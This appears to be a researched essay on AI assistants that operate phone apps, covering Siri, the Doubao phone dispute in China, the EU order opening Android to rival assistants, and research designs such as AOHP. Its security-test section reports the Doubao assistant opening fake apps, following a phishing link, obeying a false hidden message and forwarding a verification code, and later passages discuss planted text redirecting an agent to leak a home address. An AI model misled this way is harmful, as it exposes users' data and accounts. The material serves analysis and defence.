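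For now, an outside assistant on an iPhone can use its own data and any data the user lets it read, such as contacts or calendars. It can prepare a text message for the user to send, and the user can include it in a fixed sequence in Shortcuts. But the assistant can't decide for itself to find an order in one app and report the delivery time in another. Tkachenko (2025), in *It's time for more Siri openness in the Apple ecosystem*, calls App Intents a meaningful first step but argues that Apple should open its system to developers who build their own assistants.

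Apple meanwhile keeps giving its own software powers of this kind. Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* describes a feature of Apple's Passwords app that goes through websites in Safari, signs in as the user and replaces weak passwords. Few tasks on a phone are more sensitive. A rival password manager can't apply for equivalent access on iOS by showing that its agent is safer.

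Companies whose apps work with Siri are in a better position than those on Google's list for Computer Control, because Siri can use only the actions they declare. A bank can offer a balance check and leave out transfers. But users can't have Siri reorder groceries from a shop that sees no benefit in taking part. NowSecure warns companies that if they stay out, they risk losing customers who shop through Siri. Many will probably join for that reason and accept Apple's terms.

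## The Doubao phone and the apps that blocked it

Siri can act in another company's app only if the developer has declared an action for it. In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released an assistant that needed no help from developers because it operated apps through the phone's screen. The assistant, called Doubao like ByteDance's chatbot, ran on a phone made by ByteDance's partner ZTE. Within a week some of China's most popular apps had blocked the assistant from operating them, and a few would not work on the phone at all.

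### The first week

ByteDance and ZTE released the phone, the Nubia M153, on December 1 for 3,499 yuan, or about $495. *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* (Lv, Li and Zheng) describes a product for developers and people in the industry, with an assistant that could place orders, track parcels across several apps and reply to messages after a spoken command. The first batch of about 30,000 phones sold out the same day, according to 银杏科技's *当梁汝波带着豆包手机来“敲门* (2026), a Chinese commentary.

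On December 3, owners reported that WeChat had logged them out after the assistant tried to operate it. Tencent's WeChat is China's main messaging app and also handles payments, bookings and shopping. The users received a warning that their login environment was abnormal. WeChat said that it had taken no specific action and that the users might have triggered its existing security and risk controls. Two large banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told customers in their apps to turn the assistant off before continuing.

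Alibaba's apps went further. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reports that by December 6 the shopping app Taobao, the second-hand market Idle Fish and the ticket seller Damai were refusing logins on the phone even when people opened them by hand. Owners who never used the assistant could therefore lose access to Taobao on the phone too.

Doubao's team replied on the social network Weibo that it had not hacked anything. It said the assistant needed the user's authorisation before it could operate the phone, left payments and identity checks to the user, and did not store screen content in the cloud for training. The team then stopped the assistant from operating WeChat. It also restricted the assistant in financial apps, competitive games and tasks that earn users rewards, as 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) recounts.

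银杏科技 counts restrictions in 8 of 23 popular apps. Taobao, the delivery service Meituan, the payment app Alipay, the shopping app Pinduoduo and the cinema ticket seller Maoyan refused logins. WeChat, the map app Gaode and Damai allowed logins but did not let the assistant operate them, which suggests that Damai had relaxed its earlier block. Some large companies, including the retailer JD, the search company Baidu and KFC, did not block the phone, according to 数智前线's *微信AI，能避开豆包手机的窘境吗？* (2026).

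### What INJECT_EVENTS allows

INJECT_EVENTS lets the assistant tap and type, but reading the screen takes other permissions, although press reports often attribute both abilities to INJECT_EVENTS. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the component that operated apps held INJECT_EVENTS together with permissions to capture the screen and to list, rearrange and close running apps. It opened target apps on a virtual display, much as Computer Control does. Another component could record sound and see which apps the user had installed.

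No outside developer can get INJECT_EVENTS by asking the user, because Android has no dialog or switch for it. Phone makers normally keep it for their own components, but ZTE gave it to another company's assistant. One technician quoted by Lv and colleagues described that assistant as "part of the operating system, rather than as third-party software". Sacks notes in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (2026) that no rule stops other phone makers from doing the same. Doubao does ask the user for authorisation, but ByteDance chose to add that step, which Android does not require for a permission of this kind.

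A scammer can talk a user into granting accessibility access but not INJECT_EVENTS, so ZTE's arrangement is safer in this respect. It is worse for the target app, which loses a way to detect automation. An app can watch for accessibility services, as Coinbase did, but Zou and colleagues found that Android gives apps no way to tell whether an INJECT_EVENTS tap comes from a person or an agent. A bank that wants to stop automated taps therefore has little choice except to block the phone entirely.

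The switch for accessibility access also protects users less than it seems to when the phone maker supplies the assistant. According to Sacks, the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute studied AI assistants on six Chinese smartphones and found that they used accessibility permissions without notifying the user. Some turned the access off after finishing a task, but others turned it on to hail a ride and left it on.

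### Security tests of the assistant

The apps said they were protecting their users, and tests by Zou and colleagues give that claim some support. They tested the assistant on a phone, without access to its code. When the user asked for WeChat or Gmail, the assistant opened a fake version because it recognised apps by name and icon and didn't check their signatures. Computer Control's certificate check would have detected the fake apps.

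In another test, the user asked the assistant to check a recent email, which was a phishing message. The assistant tapped the link, and when the page failed to open, it copied the address into a browser without warning the user. A malicious app that already had accessibility access could also show the assistant a false message on the hidden display, where the user wouldn't see it. The assistant treated the message as real and pressed the button.

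The assistant also forwarded a message with a verification code to another contact because the user had asked it to forward the latest message. Nothing on the phone checked what the message contained or whether it should leave the messaging app.

Some protections worked. The assistant refused to delete emails or transfer money. It also failed to take screenshots of windows that an app had marked as secure, even though it had a permission for capturing them. By then, ByteDance had stopped the assistant from operating banking and messaging apps. Zou and colleagues consider this restriction effective but think it makes the assistant much less useful.

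On MobileSafetyBench, a set of test tasks for phone agents, the assistant completed about 75% of the low-risk tasks. Attacks succeeded in about 40% of the high-risk tasks according to the paper's abstract, but in more than 50% according to its introduction. Both figures are high, but the researchers were comparing the assistant with Aura, their own redesign. Most of their other findings are single demonstrations without a count of trials. They tested the preview, not the version ByteDance later sold to the public. They stress that they chose Doubao for its abilities and don't consider it uniquely insecure.

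Open-source agents made much the same mistakes in earlier tests. Unlike those agents, a misled Doubao assistant has the powers of system software, and the companies whose apps it operates had no say in giving it those powers.

### Whether the user's authorisation is enough

ByteDance argues that the assistant does only what the user has authorised, in the user's own accounts. Several Chinese lawyers defend this view. At a seminar at Fudan University's law school, Zhai Wei of the East China University of Political Science and Law argued that today's agents are tools under the user's direction (宁, 2026, *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*). On this view, a tap by the assistant is legally the user's own act, and the app has no more right to object to it than to a tap made by hand.

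*AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), an essay in the business newspaper Yicai (第一财经), describes what would follow if an assistant needed the app's permission as well as the user's. Someone could lawfully press an app's flight-search button but would break the law by having an assistant press it. An assistant's developer would have to negotiate with thousands of companies, some of them competitors, before the assistant could help an older person book a hospital appointment.

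The opposing rule is *dual authorisation*, under which an agent needs the consent of both the user and the platform. 钛媒体's *智能体第一案，判了什么*, a commentary from June, gives two reasons for it. A WeChat user can agree to let an assistant read a group chat, but the other members haven't agreed. And if an address leaks during a food order, it is unclear whether the customer should blame the assistant or the delivery company.

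The second reason seems stronger than the first. People can already forward a group message to anyone without WeChat's consent. But if a delivery company or bank can't tell an agent from a customer, it can't easily work out afterwards who made a mistake, and the user's authorisation doesn't help it do so.

Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, raised another objection at a company meeting on January 26, 2026, calling it extremely unsafe and irresponsible to record people's screens and send them to the cloud. ByteDance's assurances only partly answer this objection. An industry expert cited by Sacks says the phone uploads an image of the screen for each step of a complex task, though the servers neither store the images nor use them for training. A widely shared video had also shown a user's bank balance appearing on other devices logged in to Doubao. Sacks reports public alarm about this but no settled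 explanation of how it happened.

The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. According to 宁, most speakers at the Fudan seminar thought apps shouldn't require a second authorisation for ordinary tasks but accepted an extra safeguard for payments. ByteDance already leaves payments to the user.

### Advertising and control of the customer

Many Chinese observers think the dispute is mainly about business. Shopping apps earn money from the advertisements people see before they buy, and an assistant that goes straight to the product skips them. 虎嗅's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) argues that the app would become a back office that fills orders, while the assistant would decide which shop got them. 高 (2026), in *新豆包手机备货数十万台，AI不再硬操作头部应用*, concludes that what an AI may do on a phone depends mostly on the balance of power between companies and much less on technology or privacy.

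The companies that refused Doubao have their own assistants. Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to Taobao and Alipay early in 2026. In June Tencent began testing Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat that can order coffee through another company's service. The AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, later refused Doubao too, though their chatbots presumably have fewer payments to protect than a bank does.

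ByteDance isn't neutral either, since it also relies on advertising and runs a shopping business inside Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. An assistant that chooses where to shop could favour Douyin. Sacks reports that some people in China want to treat such assistants as gatekeepers under antitrust law for this reason.

The commercial motive doesn't rule out a real security concern, and Meituan's behaviour is consistent with both. It refused to let Doubao operate its apps through the screen, yet it was among the first 13 companies to work with Xiaowei. It also joined StepFun, a Chinese AI company whose new phone uses only the functions that apps have opened to it. Meituan opened its errand service to that phone but not food delivery. So the company accepts assistants when it can choose which functions they use, which limits both what a misled assistant can do and what a rival can take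 from it.

### A second phone that asks first

By July ByteDance had changed its approach. 高 reported that the next Doubao phone would not operate the biggest apps through the screen and would work with them only if they offered a Model Context Protocol connection. ByteDance increased its stock of phones from 30,000 to several hundred thousand and began negotiating with the large app companies.

Some phone makers already worked with WeChat in this way. When a user asks the assistant on an Honor phone to send a WeChat message, the assistant interprets the request and passes it to WeChat, which sends the message and returns the result. 高 notes that the assistant never sees WeChat's screen. In the sample task, such an assistant could text the flatmate without reading any other chats, but it would have to get the delivery time from somewhere else. Tencent applies a similar principle to Xiaowei,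 which can use a service only if both the user and the service's developer agree. Users confirm orders and pay by hand.

The consumer version of the Doubao assistant arrived on September 14, 2026, and the new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later. The assistant uses connections that apps provide when it can and otherwise works through the screen. It came with the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), ByteDance's procedure for letting developers allow or refuse the assistant. A developer can refuse everything or set limits for particular pages and intended actions, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). 罗 (2026), in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*, adds that a developer can separately forbid screenshots, simulated input or changes to content.

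For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only apps whose developers had agreed. On launch day, a reporter asked it to post, order food and shop in WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan and Taobao. It could do none of this, though it worked in ByteDance's own apps. 每日经济新闻's *豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) explains that after the 30 days, ByteDance would open apps to the assistant in order of risk unless the developer had refused.

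When the period ended on October 14, ByteDance listed 151 apps that had refused, and it extended the list to 155 by the end of the day. 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) counts 66 connected with Tencent, 23 with Alibaba, 14 with the video company Kuaishou and 11 with Meituan. The list also includes several banks and all three large telecom operators. JD and the travel company Ctrip were not on it in mid-October. People can still use the listed apps by hand. Developers can refuse at any later time, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days.

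SAEP didn't end the conflict, even in apps where the assistant took no action. On September 24, the Tencent game Honor of Kings warned owners of the new phone about their device and logged them out. Doubao's team said the assistant had done nothing in Tencent's games. A person familiar with the matter told the Chinese press that Tencent had not changed its security rules.

A reporter then played the game by hand with the operating feature off and was still banned for using third-party tools. 虎嗅's *全球首款AI智能体手机”玩不了《王者荣耀》* (2026) infers that the game's anti-cheating system reacts to what the phone can do, whether or not the assistant does it. That would also explain why Taobao had rejected manual logins in December. But Yicai Global still described the cause as unconfirmed three weeks later.

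### Chinese standards and court rulings

China seems to have no binding rule yet on whether an assistant needs the target app's consent. On the day the M153 came out, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, an industry body, published guidelines under which agents must not simulate a user to get around an app's verification measures. Lv and colleagues reported that a working system of dual authorisation would take longer.

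The most relevant statute is the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Since its 2025 revision, article 13 has forbidden businesses to use improper means, such as fraud, coercion, or avoiding or breaking technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. Yicai's essay stresses that legality under article 13 depends on how a business behaves, and that the business doesn't need the platform's permission in advance. Even on that reading, an assistant that gets around a block is in a much weaker position than one that operates an app whose developer hasn't objected.

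On April 30, 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court issued the first Chinese court order on such agents. It told the provider of an open-source agent, which used an accessibility service to tap and type for the user, to stop offering the agent for download, stop evading the technical measures the plaintiff used to block it, and delete its tutorials and data. 钛媒体 reads the order as a clear limit for products like the Doubao phone, but the order is an interim measure, and the Doubao assistant had stopped operating WeChat after WeChat objected. The order doesn't settle whether an assistant may operate an app whose developer has neither allowed nor forbidden this.

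In September, China's Supreme People's Court included a somewhat similar dispute among its model cases on unfair competition. 第一财经's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026) reports that a company sold couriers a device that tapped their phone screens for them so they could grab delivery orders faster than others. A Guangzhou court had ordered the company to pay 3 million yuan. Unlike ordering one's own lunch through an assistant, though, using the device harmed other couriers.

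Both camps in China also cite an American case in which Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. In March a federal court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site, reasoning that the customer's permission did not replace Amazon's, according to 互联网法律评论's *亚马逊赢得法院禁令* (2026). The June commentary took this as a sign that the two countries agreed on dual authorisation. In August an appeals court lifted the ban because it regarded the customer as the one visiting the site, which removed much of the case's support for dual authorisation. The decision rests on an American computer crime law, so Chinese courts can draw on its reasoning but not treat it as authority.

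### The missing consent

ZTE approved the assistant's access when it built the M153, and the user also agreed before the assistant opened WeChat. Pradeep Varakantham, a computer scientist at SMU in Singapore, was surprised that ZTE had granted such powers without the app developers' consent, SMU reported. But Android had no step for ZTE to request that consent, or for an app such as WeChat to give or refuse it. The table compares how the arrangements handle app consent.

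| Arrangement | Phone maker | User | Target app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility service | No grant needed | Turns on a switch | No formal say |
| Nubia M153 at launch | Grants INJECT_EVENTS | Authorises the assistant | No formal say |
| NaviX Ultra since October 14 | Grants system-level access | Authorises the assistant | Can refuse; silence counts as consent |
| Honor's assistant and WeChat | Builds the connection | Gives the command | Carries out the action itself |

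An app with no formal way to control an assistant's access can still block it, but only crudely. It can refuse to work on the phone, which also prevents the user from using the app. It can also mark a window as secure, but this blocks the user's screenshots as well as the assistant's and prevents the assistant from doing any task that requires reading the window.

SAEP covers one assistant on two models of phone. ByteDance wrote the rules, keeps the list and enforces it, so developers have to trust a competitor to stay out of their apps. If every phone maker adopted its own version, a small developer would have to send its refusals to all of them, and any it missed would treat it as having consented. Developers could avoid this with a single declaration inside the app if Android enforced it against every assistant. Android could also notify the app whether an assistant was operating it, which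 would give game developers less reason to ban people playing by hand.

Giving apps the right to refuse everything an assistant does would also let Tencent and Alibaba decide which assistants are worth having in China. Chi Cheng, a lawyer at the Fudan seminar, suggested sorting actions by risk. Assistants could look things up and book tickets, while the user would carry out or separately confirm anything that disposes of assets or affects their personal legal status. Android could enforce this division if apps marked those steps. Competition law would determine whether Taobao may also refuse to let an assistant search for products. ByteDance's list includes no reasons for any of the 155 refusals.

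## The EU order to open Android to rival assistants

The dispute over the Doubao phone was about which apps an assistant may operate, whereas the European Union has addressed which other companies' assistants a phone must allow. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. That access includes Computer Control and AppFunctions, which Google has so far reserved for preinstalled or approved assistants.

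### The duty in Article 6(7)

The order applies the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that regulates *gatekeepers*, the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission designated Google as a gatekeeper for Android and several other services in September 2023, and Google has had to comply since March 2024. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to let other companies use the features of its operating system free of charge and as effectively as its own services do.

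The article has an exception for measures that protect the integrity of the operating system, if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and the gatekeeper can justify them. Much of the argument over the order is about what this exception covers.

Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, gives the economic case for the duty. Most people carry only one phone, so a company can't serve them on it unless the operating system's maker gives it access. An ordinary antitrust case over that access could take a decade to produce a remedy.

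The Commission used *specification proceedings*, in which it spells out what a gatekeeper must do to comply. It has six months to finish and must consult the gatekeeper and the public. The Commission opened the Android case on January 27 and published draft measures on April 27, according to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*. The July decision is binding, but the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that such proceedings do not assess whether Google has broken the law and can't lead to fines. The Commission would need a separate investigation to do either. On the day of the July decision, it also ordered Google to share search data with competitors.

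### Eleven features

The table lists the Android features in the decision, grouped as in *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission's Q&A on the decision. The last column shows where Google may require an assistant to be certified first.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant can do | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Long press on the home button | Open over the current screen | No |
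| Activation | Always-on wake word | Start when the user says its name, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and share with assistants | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions based on the screen and sensors | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
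| Actions | Structured integration | Call functions that apps declare, as with AppFunctions | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate apps on a hidden screen, as with Computer Control | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Models that come with Android | Use Google's on-device AI models, including Gemini Nano | No |
| Resources | The assistant's own models | Install and run them on the phone | No |
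| Resources | Background execution | Run while the user is not looking, on the same terms as Google's apps | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, reports that the decision kept 12 of the 13 features in the April draft. The other feature seems to be access to Google's own apps. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), a filing by an American think tank, shows that the draft listed this access separately. The Commission now includes it under structured integration, which covers Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone.

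The commentary instead says that the Commission renamed this feature "features for access to resources", but that is the heading for the last group in the table, so eleven is the better count. The substance of the draft's other missing feature, proactive suggestions, also remains as part of context-aware intelligence.

Google must offer all 11 features on other companies' Android phones as well as its own, and can't pass the work on to the phone makers. It also can't limit the features to an assistant that holds a default role, as it does now with Computer Control. Under the order, a user could install three assistants and let each operate apps, so Android will need separate permissions and records for each.

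The order gives target apps less attention. A developer still chooses which functions to declare for assistants, but for screen automation the Commission mentions only the user's consent. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a critical reading by a blog that mainly covers Apple, concludes that an app such as Slack could not share its data with Gemini and refuse to share it with other assistants. That would prevent the kind of selective blocking seen in China, but it would also stop a company from excluding an assistant it had good reason to distrust.

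### Who certifies an assistant

Five of the 11 features are *restricted features*, for which Google may set conditions on privacy, security and integrity. These include every feature that lets an assistant act in other apps. A developer can apply to Google or to an independent certifier for an assessment, which must take no more than four weeks. An assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant".

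Google has considerable control over the certification process. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm.

However, Google can't add commercial conditions, such as a fee or a share of revenue. It also can't require certification for the other six features, though the general exception for integrity measures still applies to them.

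The decision states the criteria broadly and leaves Google to turn them into tests. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must track newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have a process for checking how well the assistant resists them.

The assistant must also have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it work out what the user wants and act on it autonomously. This is nearly the opposite of Google's rule for the accessibility interface on Play, which allows fixed scripts and bans most apps that plan their own actions. A simple automation app such as Tasker would presumably fail the EU criterion, but the Commission has provided a separate application process for services that don't use AI.

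Wolters Kluwer objects that a regulator can easily check whether Google has opened an interface, but not whether a competitor's assistant is "adequately hardened". Google could fail a rival for reasons that are hard to disprove. This is a serious problem because Google would be judging products that compete with Gemini. The main protection is that Google must publish its draft terms for comment before they take effect, so developers can object to vague tests.

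### Changes since the April draft

Certification is the most important addition to the April draft. In its consultation response, Apple (2026) argued that the draft relied solely on consent screens for security and gave Google no way to exclude a company that behaved badly. Research on permission prompts supports the first point, finding that many people approve requests without reading them. The final decision partly addresses the second.

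The change is surprising because the Commission was stricter with Apple in March 2025, when it decided how iPhones must work with other companies' connected devices. It said then that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7), or refuse them merely because it didn't trust them. It also distinguished the integrity of the operating system, which the article protects, from security and privacy in general.

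Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction between the two decisions and thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than connected devices. There are good grounds for that view, because an AI agent, unlike a pair of headphones, can read a stranger's email and then decide to send one of its own.

Several other changes give Google more leeway. The final decision moved most of the draft's early 2027 deadlines to August. The draft would also have required Google to prepare public versions of five kinds of progress report as each came due. Now Google automatically has to do this only for the final report on each feature, and for the others only if the Commission asks. This will make it harder for rival developers to spot problems early.

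The decision also specifies results more often, and technical interfaces less often, than the draft did. For wake words, the draft required Google to create or open an interface through which other companies could register their sound models. The decision requires only that they be able to register one. Wolters Kluwer argues that this makes compliance harder to check, because outsiders can test a documented interface directly. But requiring a result may also make it harder for Google to comply by offering an interface that works badly.

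### Google's objections

Google responded on the day of the decision with *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. Google said that assistants already have safe access to Android because phone makers vet them, and that the order would give outside apps powerful permissions without this vetting.

The Doubao phone weakens the case for vetting by phone makers, since ZTE gave system-level access to an assistant that researchers could fool with fake apps. Other phone makers may be more careful, and Google has more influence over phones sold in Europe. But a company that has made a deal with an assistant's developer has a commercial reason to approve the assistant, so independent certification could be better.

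Three weeks later, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) set out more detailed objections in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They run Android's security and privacy work at Google. Twelve outside security specialists signed their appeal for more consultation with experts, and several of the signers work for testing and certification firms, which may gain business from a strict scheme. Kleidermacher and Liderman support certification in principle but describe what they call loopholes.

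The most convincing objection is that certification doesn't cover the ambient data feature, so an app could get continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen without anyone checking it first. The Commission answers that the same rules on consent and awareness apply as for Google's own services, so the access should be less hidden than Google suggests. But banking malware also starts with the user's consent, and an app that can watch the screen could read account balances and one-time passwords even if it can't press any buttons.

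The Commission could fix this by adding ambient data to the restricted features. This would create little extra work for honest developers, because an assistant that acts in other apps needs certification anyway. It would mainly burden smaller services that only listen or watch, such as an app that recognises sounds for deaf people.

Google also objects that it must let users bypass certification and give even screen automation to any app. The Commission doesn't describe such a bypass in its questions and answers, but it says users will always be able to consent to any feature for the assistants they install. If Google is right, certification would have the same weakness as Android's restricted settings, which a scammer can talk people through turning off.

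The extra harm this would do is less clear. Someone who can be talked into a bypass can probably also be talked into turning on an accessibility service, which already lets malware operate a banking app. Computer Control would give the thief one more advantage, since it works on a hidden screen. A bypass also has legitimate uses, such as letting people run open-source agents whose developers can't afford certification. Android could perhaps allow a bypass only after a delay, as Google plans to do for some sideloaded apps.

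Kleidermacher and Liderman seem to overstate their objection to independent certifiers. They write that these certifiers could let assistants in without any oversight by Google or phone makers, and that Google must keep the power to approve, suspend and revoke. But on Wolters Kluwer's reading of the decision, Google approves the certifiers and can suspend assistants and revoke certificates. It apparently doesn't get a final review of each assistant before an independent certificate takes effect. With that review, Google could keep out any rival, which would defeat much of the purpose of independent certification.

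Google and Apple both point to a conflict with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to limit the ways attackers can reach a product. The Commission replies that this law and the EU's privacy law still apply. Google must therefore work out how to comply with the order and both laws at once, although certification gives it more room to do so than the April draft did.

### An honest assistant that a stranger misleads

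Certification is best suited to dealing with dishonest assistants. A criminal disguising a banking trojan as an assistant would have to submit it to a reviewer and show that its developer has a suitable security process. If the trojan got through, Google could suspend it. Certification would also discourage careless companies from collecting more data than they need, because Google may include privacy standards in its conditions.

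It offers much less protection when a non-malicious assistant reads planted text. If a certified assistant handling the sample grocery order sent the home address to the stranger, its certificate would still be valid, and Android's checks would pass as they do for Gemini.

The Commission's requirement that assistants be hardened against agentic risks presumably covers this attack. But it is hard to decide what counts as adequate hardening, because no known assistant can be guaranteed to resist planted text every time.

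A certificate may also go out of date quickly. A developer can replace the model behind an assistant on its own servers without changing the app on the phone, and the new model may be easier to mislead. The developer's duty to monitor the assistant helps, but it leaves the developer to judge whether the new model is safe enough. A stricter scheme would require a new test after each major change, but companies that release a new model every few months would have to test often, with a long wait of four weeks each time.

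The power to suspend an assistant also fits this case imperfectly. It covers harmful practices that an assistant has been "engaging in". That wording clearly applies to a company that steals data, but less clearly to an honest company whose product turns out to have a serious weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

Google could make the security test fairer and more useful by measuring how often planted text redirects an assistant, publishing the pass mark and putting Gemini through the same test. Neither the Commission's questions and answers nor the commentary mentions a test for Gemini. Without one, Google could require rival assistants to resist planted text better than Gemini does.

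Some protection would have to come from Android, because Gemini's own confirmations do not protect people who use a different assistant. Android could, for example, require confirmation before any assistant sends a message. The order forbids unnecessary friction for rivals, but a check that applies equally to Gemini should be easier to defend as necessary and proportionate. The order therefore gives Google a reason to move safeguards from its assistant into the operating system.

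Apple proposed a broader version of this idea in its May filing. Outside assistants would send each request to a trusted agent inside the operating system instead of reading other apps or acting in them directly. The agent would carry out authorised actions and check them against what the user had asked for. Such an agent could limit the data that reaches the assistant, so a misled assistant would have less to leak.

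The drawback is that the gatekeeper would build the agent that all its competitors have to work through. If the agent misunderstood or refused a request, the rival assistant would look incompetent and its developer could do nothing about it. The agent would probably also rely on a language model, so planted text could mislead it too. Apple has published few technical details, so it is hard to tell how well the agent would separate the user's wishes from a rival assistant's mistakes.

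### Why Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the EU

The order doesn't bind Apple, but the same article of the DMA applies to iPhones. When Apple announced Siri AI on June 8, 2026, it said it would not offer the assistant in the EU with iOS 27 or iPadOS 27. Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no date for a later release. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* says that people in the EU can still use Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro, presumably because the DMA duty doesn't cover those systems.

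Apple and the Commission blame each other. Apple says it spent months proposing ways, including its trusted agent, to bring Siri AI to the EU while safely supporting other assistants, and that regulators accepted none of them. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* reports the Commission's account that Apple could not develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards and instead asked for a blanket exemption, which the Commission refused.

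Both accounts may be partly true. Apple could have offered the trusted agent, failed to persuade the Commission that it gave rivals equal access, and then asked for an exemption. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the proposals. But the release on Macs shows that Apple objects to sharing Siri's access with competitors, not to people in the EU using the assistant.

The Google decision may have since weakened Apple's case. When Apple announced the delay, the Commission's published draft for Android had no certification scheme. The final version lets Google vet assistants before they can act in other apps, and Apple could ask for similar terms. Apple would still have to let certified assistants use this access without going through an Apple agent. Siri AI remained unavailable on iPhones in the EU after its September release.

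MacRumors contrasts Apple's approach with Google's, which was to put Gemini on European phones first and deal with the regulators later. Android users in the EU therefore kept Gemini while the Commission worked on its order. But as of November, Gemini could not operate apps through Computer Control in any EU country.

### The appeal and the deadlines

Google has challenged both July orders in the EU's General Court. It announced the appeals on September 29, and there seems to have been no ruling by early December. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports Google's argument that the orders would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks. Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

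An appeal to the General Court does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it, so Google has to keep preparing for these dates:

- **February 1, 2027:** Google must publish draft terms for certification so that other companies and the Commission can comment.
- **May 1, 2027:** Google must publish the final terms and start accepting applications.
- **August 1, 2027:** This is the latest date for nearly all the measures, which Google must include in Android 18.
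- **August 1, 2028:** By this date, Android 19 must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

Daring Fireball argues that Google will most likely build all this and no major assistant will use it, because the access would exist only on Android and only in the EU. It notes that Apple built a way for other companies to use their own browser engines on iPhones in the EU, and none has released one. The comparison is limited because a new browser engine makes little visible difference to most people, whereas being able to order groceries, rather than only talk about them, makes an assistant much more useful. Many of the companies involved also already have Android apps and agents that can operate a computer.

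Google could also respond by withdrawing Gemini's special access in the EU, so that no assistant has it. Daring Fireball considers this the least likely of four outcomes and doubts that the decision permits it, since the measures are written on the assumption that Google will build the access for others. Withholding a new feature is easier than removing an old one, as Apple has shown with Siri. If Google keeps Gemini's screen automation out of the EU, the Commission may have to decide whether rivals are entitled to an Android feature that Google's own assistant doesn't use there.

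## Research designs that make the agent a separate party in the operating system

The EU order determines which assistants may act in Android apps, but not how Android should limit an approved assistant that a stranger misleads. Several research groups have proposed solutions in which the operating system treats the assistant as a party separate from both the user and the apps, rather than as another app with permissions. The system then applies rules to what the assistant reads, what it does and where data goes next.

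Some of these designs rely on *information-flow control*, which restricts where data may go after an agent has read it and enforces those limits as the data moves. Ahn and Lee's modified Android used a crude version that blocked every message for a minute after the agent had read an untrusted app. A more useful system has to distinguish between kinds of data, such as a delivery time and a home address.

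### Private data that the agent never sees

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Android Open Harness Project, a modified version of Android that runs ordinary apps but keeps private data away from the agent. When the agent opens a page with a home address on it, AOHP replaces the address with a placeholder made up of the data type and a unique code. The agent can tell that the page contains an address and can refer to it later, but it can't read the address itself. AOHP does the same with private data in files, notifications and replies from other software.

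The real values stay in a vault. When a task needs one, the agent gives its placeholder to a trusted part of the system, the vault executor, and specifies an operation. The executor can format the value, check it, or compare or combine it with another. If the result is still private, the executor returns another placeholder. When a form needs an address, the executor fills in the field itself.

AOHP also attaches a *taint* to each private value, which records where the value came from. The taint stays with the value when the agent copies it, changes it or combines it with something else. Before the value leaves the system's control, for example in a message or a form, AOHP checks its source and destination, the purpose, how sensitive the action is and whether the user has approved it.

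If AOHP needs the user's approval, it can show where the data comes from, why the agent is requesting it, where it will go and what will happen as a result. An ordinary Android prompt only names an app and a resource.

### Reordering the groceries under AOHP's rules

If AOHP recognises the home address as private, the sample task, with its planted request for that address, would go roughly like this:

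1. The agent opens last week's order. It sees the groceries and a placeholder for the address. It also sees the stranger's text, because AOHP hides private data, not instructions.

2. The agent fills the cart. If the grocery app already has the address on file, nothing needs to leave the vault. If the checkout page asks for it, the executor checks that the data is going to the grocery app and fills in the field.

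3. AOHP asks the user to confirm the purchase, as it does before any purchase.

4. The agent texts the delivery time to the flatmate. A delivery time probably doesn't count as private, so the text itself needs no approval. The flatmate's phone number might, because AOHP can protect phone numbers too.

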